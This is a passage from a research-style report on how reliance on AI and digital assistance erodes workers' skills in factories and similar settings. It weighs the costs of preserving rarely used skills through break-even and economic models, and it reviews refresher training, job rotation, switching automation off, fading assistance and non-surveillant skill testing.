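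The 2026 study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* followed AI users for about six months, twice as long as the patent experiment, but it provides much less evidence about skill. Its three waves surveyed 21, 36 and 23 students and staff at one German institute, and the participants were not all the same each time. They worked on four mathematical problems in each wave but were free to use ChatGPT, so the results don't measure their unaided skill. The reported decline in accuracy from 95.2% to 47.8% is the difference between the easiest problem and the hardest, not a change over time.

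### What carries over to factories

The pilots' results are probably most relevant to assembly workers who follow step-by-step guidance. These workers still use their hands all day, so they are likely to stay dexterous, but they may lose track of the sequence of steps and the reasons behind it. The results are not evidence that manual skill is safe when a machine takes over the whole task, because the pilots had years of experience and still flew by hand at times, unlike the sewing recruits on automated machines.

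How often a task comes up affects whether people can learn from an aid. Packaging operators who clear a hundred stoppages in a shift might remember a good suggestion, as the support agents did, but a control room operator who sees a particular fault once in two years will not remember even a good one.

Feedback differs even more between these jobs. A support agent can usually tell within minutes whether a reply has helped. A doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, or only years later when the patient has cancer, so she has little chance of noticing that her searching has become worse. Assembly is closer to customer support, at least where a misplaced part will not fit. Fault diagnosis can be closer to colonoscopy, as it was at the yoghurt plant.

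Support agents and lawyers could also ignore their assistant, and this may be the hardest condition to reproduce on a shop floor. A lawyer who dislikes a suggested claim can write her own and compare the two. An assembler whose system checks every step has to follow the projected instructions, even if she knows a better order. A maintenance technician often has more freedom, because she can inspect the machine and diagnose the fault herself before she opens the diagnostic aid. If any industrial workers share the gains seen among senior lawyers, experienced maintenance technicians are the most likely to do so.

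## When it pays to preserve a skill that is rarely used

A maintenance technician can keep her diagnostic skill by working out each fault before she opens the digital aid, but this takes time while the production line is stopped. If she rarely has to manage without the aid, her employer may reasonably doubt that the skill is worth the lost production.

### The case for letting a skill go

The argument that erosion is harmless depends on the aid doing the task better than the worker and being nearly always available. If both conditions hold, practising the task unaided wastes time that the worker could spend on work the aid cannot do.

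Calculators are the usual precedent for digital assistance. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. But calculators are almost always right, and most people learn arithmetic before they depend on one. *Brainrot* (2026) describes calculators as having little or no negative effect on adults who already know the mathematics, which gives little reassurance about recruits who have used a diagnostic aid since their first day. The evidence on generative AI is also less encouraging so far. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better work with AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it.

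An aid may be available less often when it is needed than its average availability suggests. Suppose it works 99% of the time and a line has 100 stoppages a year that need a diagnosis. If the aid's outages are unrelated to the stoppages, the operator has to diagnose about one stoppage a year without it. But a power dip or network failure can stop the machine and the aid together, so she may have to work without it more often than that.

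The aid can also be useless while it is running. If the plant changes its packaging film, the right sealing temperature changes too, and an aid trained on data from the old film may keep reporting a heater fault. An aid can even make people's work worse on problems outside its range. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI made consultants more productive on tasks it could handle but worsened their work on a task it could not, because they followed its answers too closely.

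Someone also has to check the aid's output, which takes skill even when nothing has broken down. According to *Borrowed expertise*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, experienced people direct AI well because they spent their careers learning what a good answer looks like, and fewer newcomers now get that training.

Checking doesn't always take much skill, though. If a wrong diagnosis wastes only a cheap sensor and two minutes, the operator can try the suggestion and see whether the alarm returns. The argument that losing a skill is harmless also holds for a factory that has spare pocket-sewing machines and will never sew pockets by hand again. It is weakest where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice.

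### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much depends on the cost of downtime. An operator practises diagnosis without the aid for 40 hours a year, and her time costs €40 an hour, so the practice costs €1,600. Without it, she would need an extra half hour for each stoppage she has to handle unaided. Downtime costs €1,000 an hour, so her lost skill costs €500 per unaided stoppage. Practice pays if

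number of unaided stoppages a year > 1,600 / 500 = 3.2

On a line with 160 stoppages a year that need a diagnosis, preserving the skill would pay if the aid were unavailable or wrong in at least 2% of them. If downtime cost only €100 an hour, the threshold would rise to 32 stoppages, or 20%, and the plant would probably do better to let the skill lapse.

The threshold also rises if practice restores only part of the skill. If practice saves a quarter of an hour per stoppage instead of half an hour, the plant needs 6.4 unaided stoppages a year to break even. Shift work raises the threshold too, because every operator needs the practice but only the one on duty can use it. For a line with four operators working in turn, the cost is €6,400 and the break-even point is 12.8 unaided stoppages a year.

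The risk of a rare disaster strengthens the case for practice. Suppose practice also prevents an accident that would cost €200,000 and has a 5% chance of happening in any year. Preventing it is worth €10,000 a year on average, far more than the practice costs even with four operators. A manager who counts only stoppages would miss this benefit. Refineries and chemical plants may have more to fear from one such accident than from all their ordinary faults.

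### Trading output now for skill later

The break-even example treats lost skill as a fixed half hour. Singh and colleagues instead model how a worker's skill changes with how much she is involved in a task. Over two periods, a firm decides how much of the task to route through her and how much to leave to an AI that does it better. They call her involvement engagement, h, which runs from 0 to 1. Because the AI can do the whole task alone, the model describes automation rather than assistance, but an operator who accepts every diagnosis from an aid is in much the same position as a worker whose task is automated.

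Write α for the share of tasks that the AI completes correctly when it works, s for the share that the worker completes correctly alone, and π for the probability that the AI fails. The share completed is then

α + δh(s − α) when the AI works, and s when it fails

where δ measures how much her involvement affects the result. Since she is worse than the AI, engaging her lowers output today. Her skill in the next period is

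s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

where γ is the rate at which she loses skill by relying on the AI and φ is the rate at which she learns by staying involved.

Suppose that out of 100 faults the AI clears 90 when it works and the operator clears 60 alone. The AI fails 10% of the time, and δ is 0.2. Two of the illustrations in the article use γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, which give these results:

| Engagement | Faults cleared now, out of 100 | Faults she could clear alone next period |
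|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 51.9 |
| Half | 84.3 | 56.6 |
| Full | 81.6 | 61.4 |

To keep her skill exactly at 60, the firm has to set engagement at γ/(φπ + γ), or about 86%. If the AI failed only 1% of the time, engagement would have to be about 98%. In the model, she learns partly by taking over when the AI fails. A more reliable AI therefore gives her less practice, which is Bainbridge's irony, and the firm has to involve her more in the rest of the work.

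This result depends on the model's assumption that people learn most from an AI that fails some of the time. If learning depended only on how often the AI works, the required engagement would be γ/(φ + γ), or 37.5%, however reliable the AI was.

As the AI becomes more reliable, a firm whose workers cannot leave has less reason to engage them, because it will need their skill less often. In the example, full engagement would mean giving up 5.4 faults now to gain only about 0.9 in the next period, so the firm would not choose it. But the model includes only one later period, and a task has the same value in it whether or not the AI has failed. It therefore probably understates the value of skill in a plant where a stoppage that workers must fix without the AI costs far more than a routine one.

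### Who pays for a skill that workers can take elsewhere

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) asked why a firm would train workers who can leave. He distinguished general training, useful to many employers, from specific training, useful only to the firm that provides it. A machinist trained in the army has a general skill, because steel and aircraft firms want it too.

In a competitive labour market, general training raises a worker's wage by as much as it raises her productivity, since other firms would otherwise hire her away. Her employer gets nothing back, so it won't pay. The worker pays instead by accepting a lower wage while she trains:

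wage during training = value of what she could otherwise produce − cost of training

If the operator's 40 hours of practice were entirely general, she would have to accept €1,600 less that year in return for higher pay later. If the training is specific to the firm, whichever side pays for all of it loses that investment when the other ends the job. Becker therefore expected the firm and the worker to share the cost and the return, with the firm paying her more afterwards than she could earn elsewhere so that she stays.

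Fault diagnosis combines general and plant-specific knowledge. Knowing how a heater, sensor and controller work together is useful in any packaging plant, but knowing that dust makes one conveyor belt slippery is useful only in the plant with that belt. By Becker's reasoning, a firm should be more willing to pay for the plant-specific knowledge.

Employers often pay for general training anyway. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) attribute this to imperfect labour markets. If training raises a worker's productivity more than her pay, perhaps because she cannot easily find another job, her employer keeps part of the return.

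Singh and colleagues reach a conclusion like Becker's with a different argument. In their main model, pay depends only on the skill a worker already has, so the firm cannot lower her wage while it keeps her engaged, and it bears all of the lost output. Two identical firms compete for workers, who choose between them again in the second period and take their skill with them. Each firm then earns the same expected profit from a worker's skill, whichever firm built it. When workers care little about the skill a job offers, both firms engage them no more than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and typically less.

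In one numerical example, a firm that builds no skill earns 7.732 per worker, while a rival that builds skill earns 7.465. But the AI in that example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it is not much like an established diagnostic aid.

Mobility can also strengthen the incentive. If workers care a lot about learning, a firm may attract them by keeping them engaged. It would then favour workers whose skill is close to the AI's, because engaging them reduces output only slightly and their extra skill is worth more in the labour market. A firm that only wants a fallback would favour its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn.

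### Effort and unreliable AI

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to make. Her output depends on her skill, her effort and the AI's help. Effort is a burden to her, so she makes less of it when the AI does more. But she gains skill through effort, and her skill tends to decay over time.

A reliable AI never lowers output at a given level of skill, but it can lower output overall because more help leaves more workers at the lower levels. For example, if skilled operators clear 10 faults a shift, unskilled ones clear 6, and three quarters of operators are skilled, the average is 9. If an aid raises those rates to 10.5 and 7 but the share of skilled operators eventually drops to 40%, the average falls to 8.4. In the model, overall output falls only if skill decays fast enough and depends strongly enough on effort.

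Unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody's skill changes. In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI's answer is any good. Suppose she considers effort worthwhile only if it adds more than a fifth of the job's output. When the AI works less than 80% of the time, she does the whole job herself. At 81%, she relies on the AI instead. If she has no skill of her own, she now completes only 81% of the work, so a slightly better AI has reduced output. If her skill let her do half the job without effort, she would complete 90.5%. Skill therefore reduces the output lost when an AI she has stopped checking fails.

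Aouad and colleagues then let workers inspect the AI's output first and assume skilled workers are better at spotting its failures. Skilled workers can then save their effort for the cases where the AI has failed, and this effort maintains their skill. Unskilled workers cannot tell good output from bad, so they may stop trying and fall further behind. This would fit the tentative difference between senior and junior patent lawyers.

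The workers in the main model are short-sighted, but Aouad and colleagues find that output can still fall when workers plan ahead. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) likewise shows that someone who foresees the erosion of skills may still choose it for higher productivity now. Teaching managers about skill decay might therefore not be enough to prevent it.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

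Both models show what follows from their assumptions, and neither estimates its rates of learning and decay from factory data. The evidence for the assumptions is uneven:

| Assumption | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose skill that they do not use | Both | Good evidence that this happens, but the speed varies widely and factory data cover mainly beginners |
| People learn most from an AI that sometimes fails | Singh and colleagues | No direct measurement; in the investment puzzles, people who saw an early mistake seemed to learn more |
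| Workers at least as good as the AI lose no skill | Singh and colleagues | No direct measurement; doubtful, since disuse can weaken an expert's skill too |
| Workers choose jobs partly for the skill they build | Singh and colleagues | Surveys in which workers say so, but no estimate for factories |
| Workers make less effort when AI helps more | Aouad and colleagues | Some experimental support, but not from months of factory work |

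*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports the last assumption with randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it.

Singh and colleagues suggest that firms could measure skill by having workers do some tasks without the AI, and measure erosion by repeating these tests after periods of heavy reliance on it. They also point to existing studies, including the experiments with programmers and high-school students, as guides to the rates of erosion and learning. But the participants in those two experiments were learning something new, so the results mainly concern forgone learning. A plant that wants to use the model would have to test its own experienced operators.

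### Where the firm and the worker disagree

In the model, the firm wants only enough skill to cope when the AI fails, because more skill also means higher wages. The worker has reason to want more. Suppose practice maintains a general diagnostic skill that would earn an operator €2 an hour more at another plant, or €3,200 over 1,600 hours. Her own plant has only one unaided stoppage a year, so practice saves it €500 but costs €1,600. The plant would drop the practice, even though she and the plant together would gain more than it costs.

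If the plant has to match the higher wage to keep her, its costs rise to €4,800 a year, and the threshold rises from 3.2 to 9.6 unaided stoppages. She could offer to pay for the practice herself, as Becker would suggest, but a fixed pay scale may rule this out. She may also be unable to practise on her own time, because the machine belongs to the plant.

The skill also gives operators bargaining power, which widens their disagreement with employers over preserving it. If only one operator can restart the line, that operator is hard to replace, and the employer may welcome an aid that changes this, much as Braverman argued. But the employer may then depend on the aid's supplier instead. If nobody in the plant can work without the aid, the supplier can charge more for the software and for sending a technician.

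The worker also bears most of the risk if the plant closes. Her experience with one supplier's aid may be of little use to an employer that uses another, while an understanding of how machines fail would be useful in both places. This matters less to an operator about to retire than to a 25-year-old, who may work for several more employers.

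## Practice, job rotation and design that keep skills alive

Managers who want to preserve a rarely used skill can hold refreshers, move workers between jobs, switch the technology off occasionally, or choose an assistance system that leaves workers something to figure out. Researchers have tested refreshers in a fair number of experiments, though often on students and over a few weeks. The case for the other remedies depends more on experience and plausible reasoning.

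### Refreshers for a rarely used procedure

Starting up a chemical plant is hazardous, and operators seldom do it. In 2014 Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, published two experiments on how people can keep this skill, with 68 participants in each. Kluge described the schedule in *Cognitive Readiness* (2016). Participants learned an 11-step procedure for starting up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, two groups had a 20-minute refresher while a control group had none. After another week, everyone had to start up the plant again.

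One experiment tested practice and skill demonstration, and the other tested symbolic rehearsal and a knowledge test:

| Refresher | What people did | Result a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Repeated the start-up | Kept the skill |
| Skill demonstration | Carried out the start-up as a test | Kept the skill, but with a higher mental workload |
| Symbolic rehearsal | Went through the steps without operating the plant | Kept the knowledge, but with a moderate loss of skill |
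| Procedural knowledge test | Recalled the steps | Kept the knowledge, but with a moderate loss of skill |

Refresher training seems to preserve mainly the skills people practice in it. An operator who reviews the steps on paper every year may pass a written test but still make mistakes at the controls.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared practice, a skill test and symbolic rehearsal directly. They taught 240 engineering students one of three versions of the start-up and randomly divided those learning each version into four groups. A week after the refresher, the students made the following share of all possible mistakes on their first attempt:

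| Version of the start-up | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Second sequence to run in parallel | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across the three versions, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than the skill test did. But the overall benefit of refreshers was not statistically significant when the last steps depended on a temperature.

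Students who practised may have done better simply because they ran the start-up four times and could use the manual, while students in the skill test had a single attempt. Frank and Kluge suggest that the skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they report that both took about 30 minutes. The skill test also needed an experimenter for each student, whereas students practised in groups of four. A plant would probably get more from practice.

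The advantage of a refresher can disappear quickly once people resume the task. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested 76 students two weeks after training. Those who had practised the start-up in between produced about 267 litres of purified gas on their first attempt, compared with 138 litres for the others. By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly. Refreshers are therefore most valuable when the first attempt has to succeed, as in an emergency. For a start-up planned months ahead, a few practice runs the day before might work as well as refreshers throughout the year.

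### Matching the refresher to the worker

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 publications on mentally demanding tasks and concluded that any refresher is better than none. That is slightly too strong, because in the version of the start-up that depended on a temperature, Frank and Kluge's students averaged less than a litre of gas after symbolic rehearsal, compared with 19 litres without a refresher.

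The review's advice depends on how experienced the worker is. Less experienced workers should practise the task itself, because they still need to make its steps routine. Experienced workers can gain more from thinking through how parts of the system affect one another, which might overwhelm a beginner. The advice for beginners fits the start-up experiments. Its advice for experienced workers is less certain, because it draws partly on research on initial training and the start-up experiments by Frank and Kluge included only novices.

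Some inexpensive refreshers do less than their promoters suggest. *How to keep knowledge alive for emergencies*, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release on the review, says that watching a video can bring back skills and help people apply them to new situations. But in the study the review describes, watching videos of good and bad performance helped people cope with a new situation without reducing the decay of what they had learned.

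Klostermann and colleagues left out manual tasks, so their review offers little guidance on sewing or assembly. They also found no studies of refresher training for whole crews doing mentally demanding work, although crews can lose their ability to coordinate even when each member remembers the job.

### Simulators that do not resemble the plant

Practising on a simulator avoids lost output and spoiled products, but few plants seem to have one. Felkl, Dietrich and Conein (2024) surveyed 50 skilled workers and 160 managers in German chemical and pharmaceutical production for *Nachhaltiger Kompetenzerhalt für Nicht-Routine-Situationen in digitalisierten Arbeitsumgebungen*. Only 12% reported that their plant used simulators, while half wanted them. Only 3% reported using virtual reality, and 3% augmented reality.

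Klostermann and colleagues found that a simulator's physical resemblance to the plant matters less for retaining skills than whether the exercise requires the same thinking. An operator can practise balancing heat and flow in a distillation column on a cheap desktop simulator that looks nothing like the plant, as long as the simulated column responds to her adjustments as the real one would.

The objection is stronger for people who work beside the machines. One shift leader told Felkl and colleagues that a running plant is like a concert, and an operator has to hear when one machine plays a wrong note. Kluge shows that the same refinery pressure gauge looks different at midday and at sunset. A simulator without realistic sounds and light cannot teach workers to notice such differences. It can also mislead them if nobody updates it when the plant changes.

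### Job rotation

Rotation has some experimental support: among the sewing operators, alternating between manual and automated machines mostly prevented skill decay but not forgone learning.

In chemical plants, the support for job rotation comes from workers' experience. A shift leader told Felkl and colleagues that when the automated filling line jams and someone has to run it by hand, people who regularly work there cope better than control-room staff sent down to help. This is plausible, but the control-room staff may never have known the line as well, so the remark does not show that rotation would prevent skills from decaying.

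Time spent in an area is also a poor measure of practice, because an operator who rotates through the control room every month may never start up the plant. Kluge describes an experiment in which one group ran the simulated plant in normal operation for 20 minutes in each of two weeks between training and the final test. Kluge concludes that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for a rare task such as a start-up.

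Holidays cause a similar problem. Some of the people Felkl and colleagues interviewed said that even planned work, such as shutting down a plant for cleaning, could go badly because part of the shift had been away when the others learned how to do it. A plant should therefore record who has done each rare task, as well as where people have worked.

HSE (2001), a staffing assessment method from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes a minimum number of monthly hours in the control room for operators who cover for others there. Such a rule is easy to check, but it should probably specify some tasks as well as hours.

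Rotation has drawbacks too. A worker who returns to a job after several weeks will probably be slower and make more mistakes at first. If she rotates evenly through six jobs, she gets only a sixth of the practice in each, so a newcomer may never become good at any of them. It makes more sense to rotate workers through the few jobs whose skills the plant would need in a breakdown.

Mixing crews might also help. Klostermann and colleagues describe research in which teams whose members changed between training and a later test had more accurate knowledge and worked together better at the test. They call the result counterintuitive, and it is not enough reason for a plant to reorganise its shifts, but it suggests that new colleagues need not make a crew less prepared.

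### Switching the technology off

Plants with advanced process control can give operators practice in manual control by turning the software off. Control Global, a trade publication, reports that some people noticed their staff were less adept at running complex units when the software was offline. In the Chemical Processing podcast, Strobhar says some companies responded by switching it off for a week at a time, based on little more than "gut feel". Strobhar cites no evidence on how often operators need this practice or how long it should last.

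If skill falls within two weeks, as it did in the experiment at Lamar University, an occasional week of manual control leaves operators out of practice for most of the year. Strobhar suggests that an hour per shift might work better. On twelve-hour shifts, the software would be off about 8% of the time, the same as with one manual week in twelve. Every operator would practise on every shift, whereas some might be on holiday during a manual week.

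But an hour may be too short for a slow process to show the full effect of an adjustment, and an operator who runs a stable unit by hand for an hour learns little about emergencies. She may also make a worse product while she practises. Strobhar says that, as of 2023, the Center for Operator Performance still planned to study three alternatives: simulators, short videos or questions sent to operators during their work, and clearer displays.

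Some companies accept the loss instead. According to Strobhar, some batch plants, which make a product in separate lots, have become so complex that nobody can run them manually when the automation fails.

### Assistance that fades

An assistance system could start with full instructions and withdraw them as the worker improves. The experiments that gradually reduced projected instructions give this idea some support, though some workers may need a way to bring back hidden information.

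Deciding when to withdraw help is the difficult part. In Kluge's account of simulator training, beginners can use "training wheels" that block dangerous actions, and the challenge is scheduling their removal. Speed controlled the adaptive projections at the sheltered workplace, but it is a questionable sign that a worker is ready for less help, because a worker can become very fast at following lights without learning the sequence.

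A better system might wait a few seconds before lighting the next parts bin. If the worker reaches for the right one before the light comes on, she has shown that she remembers the step. After several correct choices, the system could stop showing that light unless she asks. This is a proposal, so a plant that tries it should test the workers without the lights some weeks later and count the extra assembly errors in the meantime.

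### Asking for a diagnosis and explaining the advice

A diagnostic aid could prompt the operator for her own diagnosis before showing its answer. She would then practise diagnosis at every stoppage and find out at once whether hers matched the aid's. The closest evidence comes from the school mathematics experiment, in which a chatbot that gave hints did not lower later exam grades, though those students were not under pressure to restart a production line.

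This design lengthens stoppages. If downtime costs €1,000 an hour, as in the break-even example, two extra minutes at each of 160 stoppages would cost about €5,300 a year. Experienced operators may also resent having to explain a fault they have seen many times, and type in anything to get past the question. The aid could ask only about unusual faults, or at one stoppage in four.

Leaving the final decision to workers is probably not enough to maintain their skills. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, write that a system that gives advice but requires users to decide maintains their skill, citing 2022 work by Schemmer and colleagues. But people in the investment puzzles also made every decision themselves, and still seemed to learn less with the aid than without it. Workers seem to need to think about the problem before accepting the answer.

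Explanations might encourage this. Crowston and Bolici also cite a 2023 study by Arnold and colleagues in which a system that presented experts' knowledge and explained its advice improved novices' skills. The 2026 experiments with students and programmers are broadly consistent with that finding, but those participants chose how to use the AI. An operator who gets an explanation she did not ask for may skip it, especially while the line is stopped.

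Some designs help people perform without preserving their skill. Gaze guiding, for example, directs an operator's attention to the part of the screen needed for the next step. According to Klostermann and colleagues, it increased output and reduced errors after a period without practice, but did not prevent skill decay. It therefore helps operators only while it is working, and does not replace refresher training.

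### Teaching how the whole system works

Training in how a process works might help operators with faults that no procedure covers. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell trained 25 people extensively on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some learned procedures for dealing with faults, and others learned how the parts of the system interact. Eight months later, 17 of the 25 took another test without having practised in between.

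The kind of training affected people's strategies and their understanding of the system, but made little difference to how well they controlled it. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Earlier studies they cite also had mixed results. In one, people who had learned how a system's components worked were better at new faults than people who had learned rules for diagnosis. In others, people with procedural training did at least as well even on new faults.

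Sauer and colleagues also found no general decline in performance after eight months, whereas Frank and Kluge's students made many mistakes after only two weeks. The tasks differed, but the extensive training in Sauer and colleagues' study probably helped participants retain their skills. Klostermann and colleagues also conclude that people retain more when they learn a task better initially. A plant may therefore gain more from giving newcomers longer initial training than from a brief lesson on the whole process, such as the ten-minute introduction in the Potsdam experiment.

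### Measuring unaided skill without surveillance

Because research has not established a reliable schedule for refreshers, a plant has to test its own workers. Twice a year, each operator could diagnose two or three faults with the digital aid off, on a simulator or a machine already out of service for maintenance. The trainer would pick the faults from a set of similar difficulty, so that nobody could memorise the answers, and record whether the operator found the cause and how long it took. The first attempt should be the one that counts, since a few more attempts can hide the effect of a long break.

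The plant could use the same tests to find out whether a remedy works. For example, it could give a randomly chosen half of the operators a refresher in spring and the rest in autumn. It could then test everyone in summer and compare those who have had the refresher with those still waiting for it. In a small plant the result will be imprecise. If individual changes in score have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average change among 16 operators has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Taking the test also gives operators some practice, which is good for the plant but makes the effect of the refresher harder to see.

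Workers may reasonably fear that managers will use test results against them, and that fear could distort the results. Kluge and colleagues had some of their students do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic on camera, in front of an unresponsive panel, before starting up the plant. The stressed students produced as much gas as the others but missed more of the tank checks they had to make at the same time. A refresher did not protect them. The panel did not watch the start-up, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about tests at work. Kluge and colleagues also cite research that links electronic performance monitoring to stress.

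To keep the test from becoming surveillance, a plant could announce the dates in advance and record nothing during ordinary work. Individual results would go only to the operator and the trainer. Managers would see the average change for a group large enough to hide each person's score, and an agreement with the workers' representatives would bar using scores to decide pay or dismissals.

Keeping results completely confidential is harder to justify where one person's mistake could cause an explosion. HSE describes regular simulator or desktop exercises on major hazards, with an assessment of every operator. If an operator fails one, the shift manager needs to know that the operator should not run the control room alone yet. The trainer can report this without passing on the score, and the plant can give the operator more practice during paid hours.
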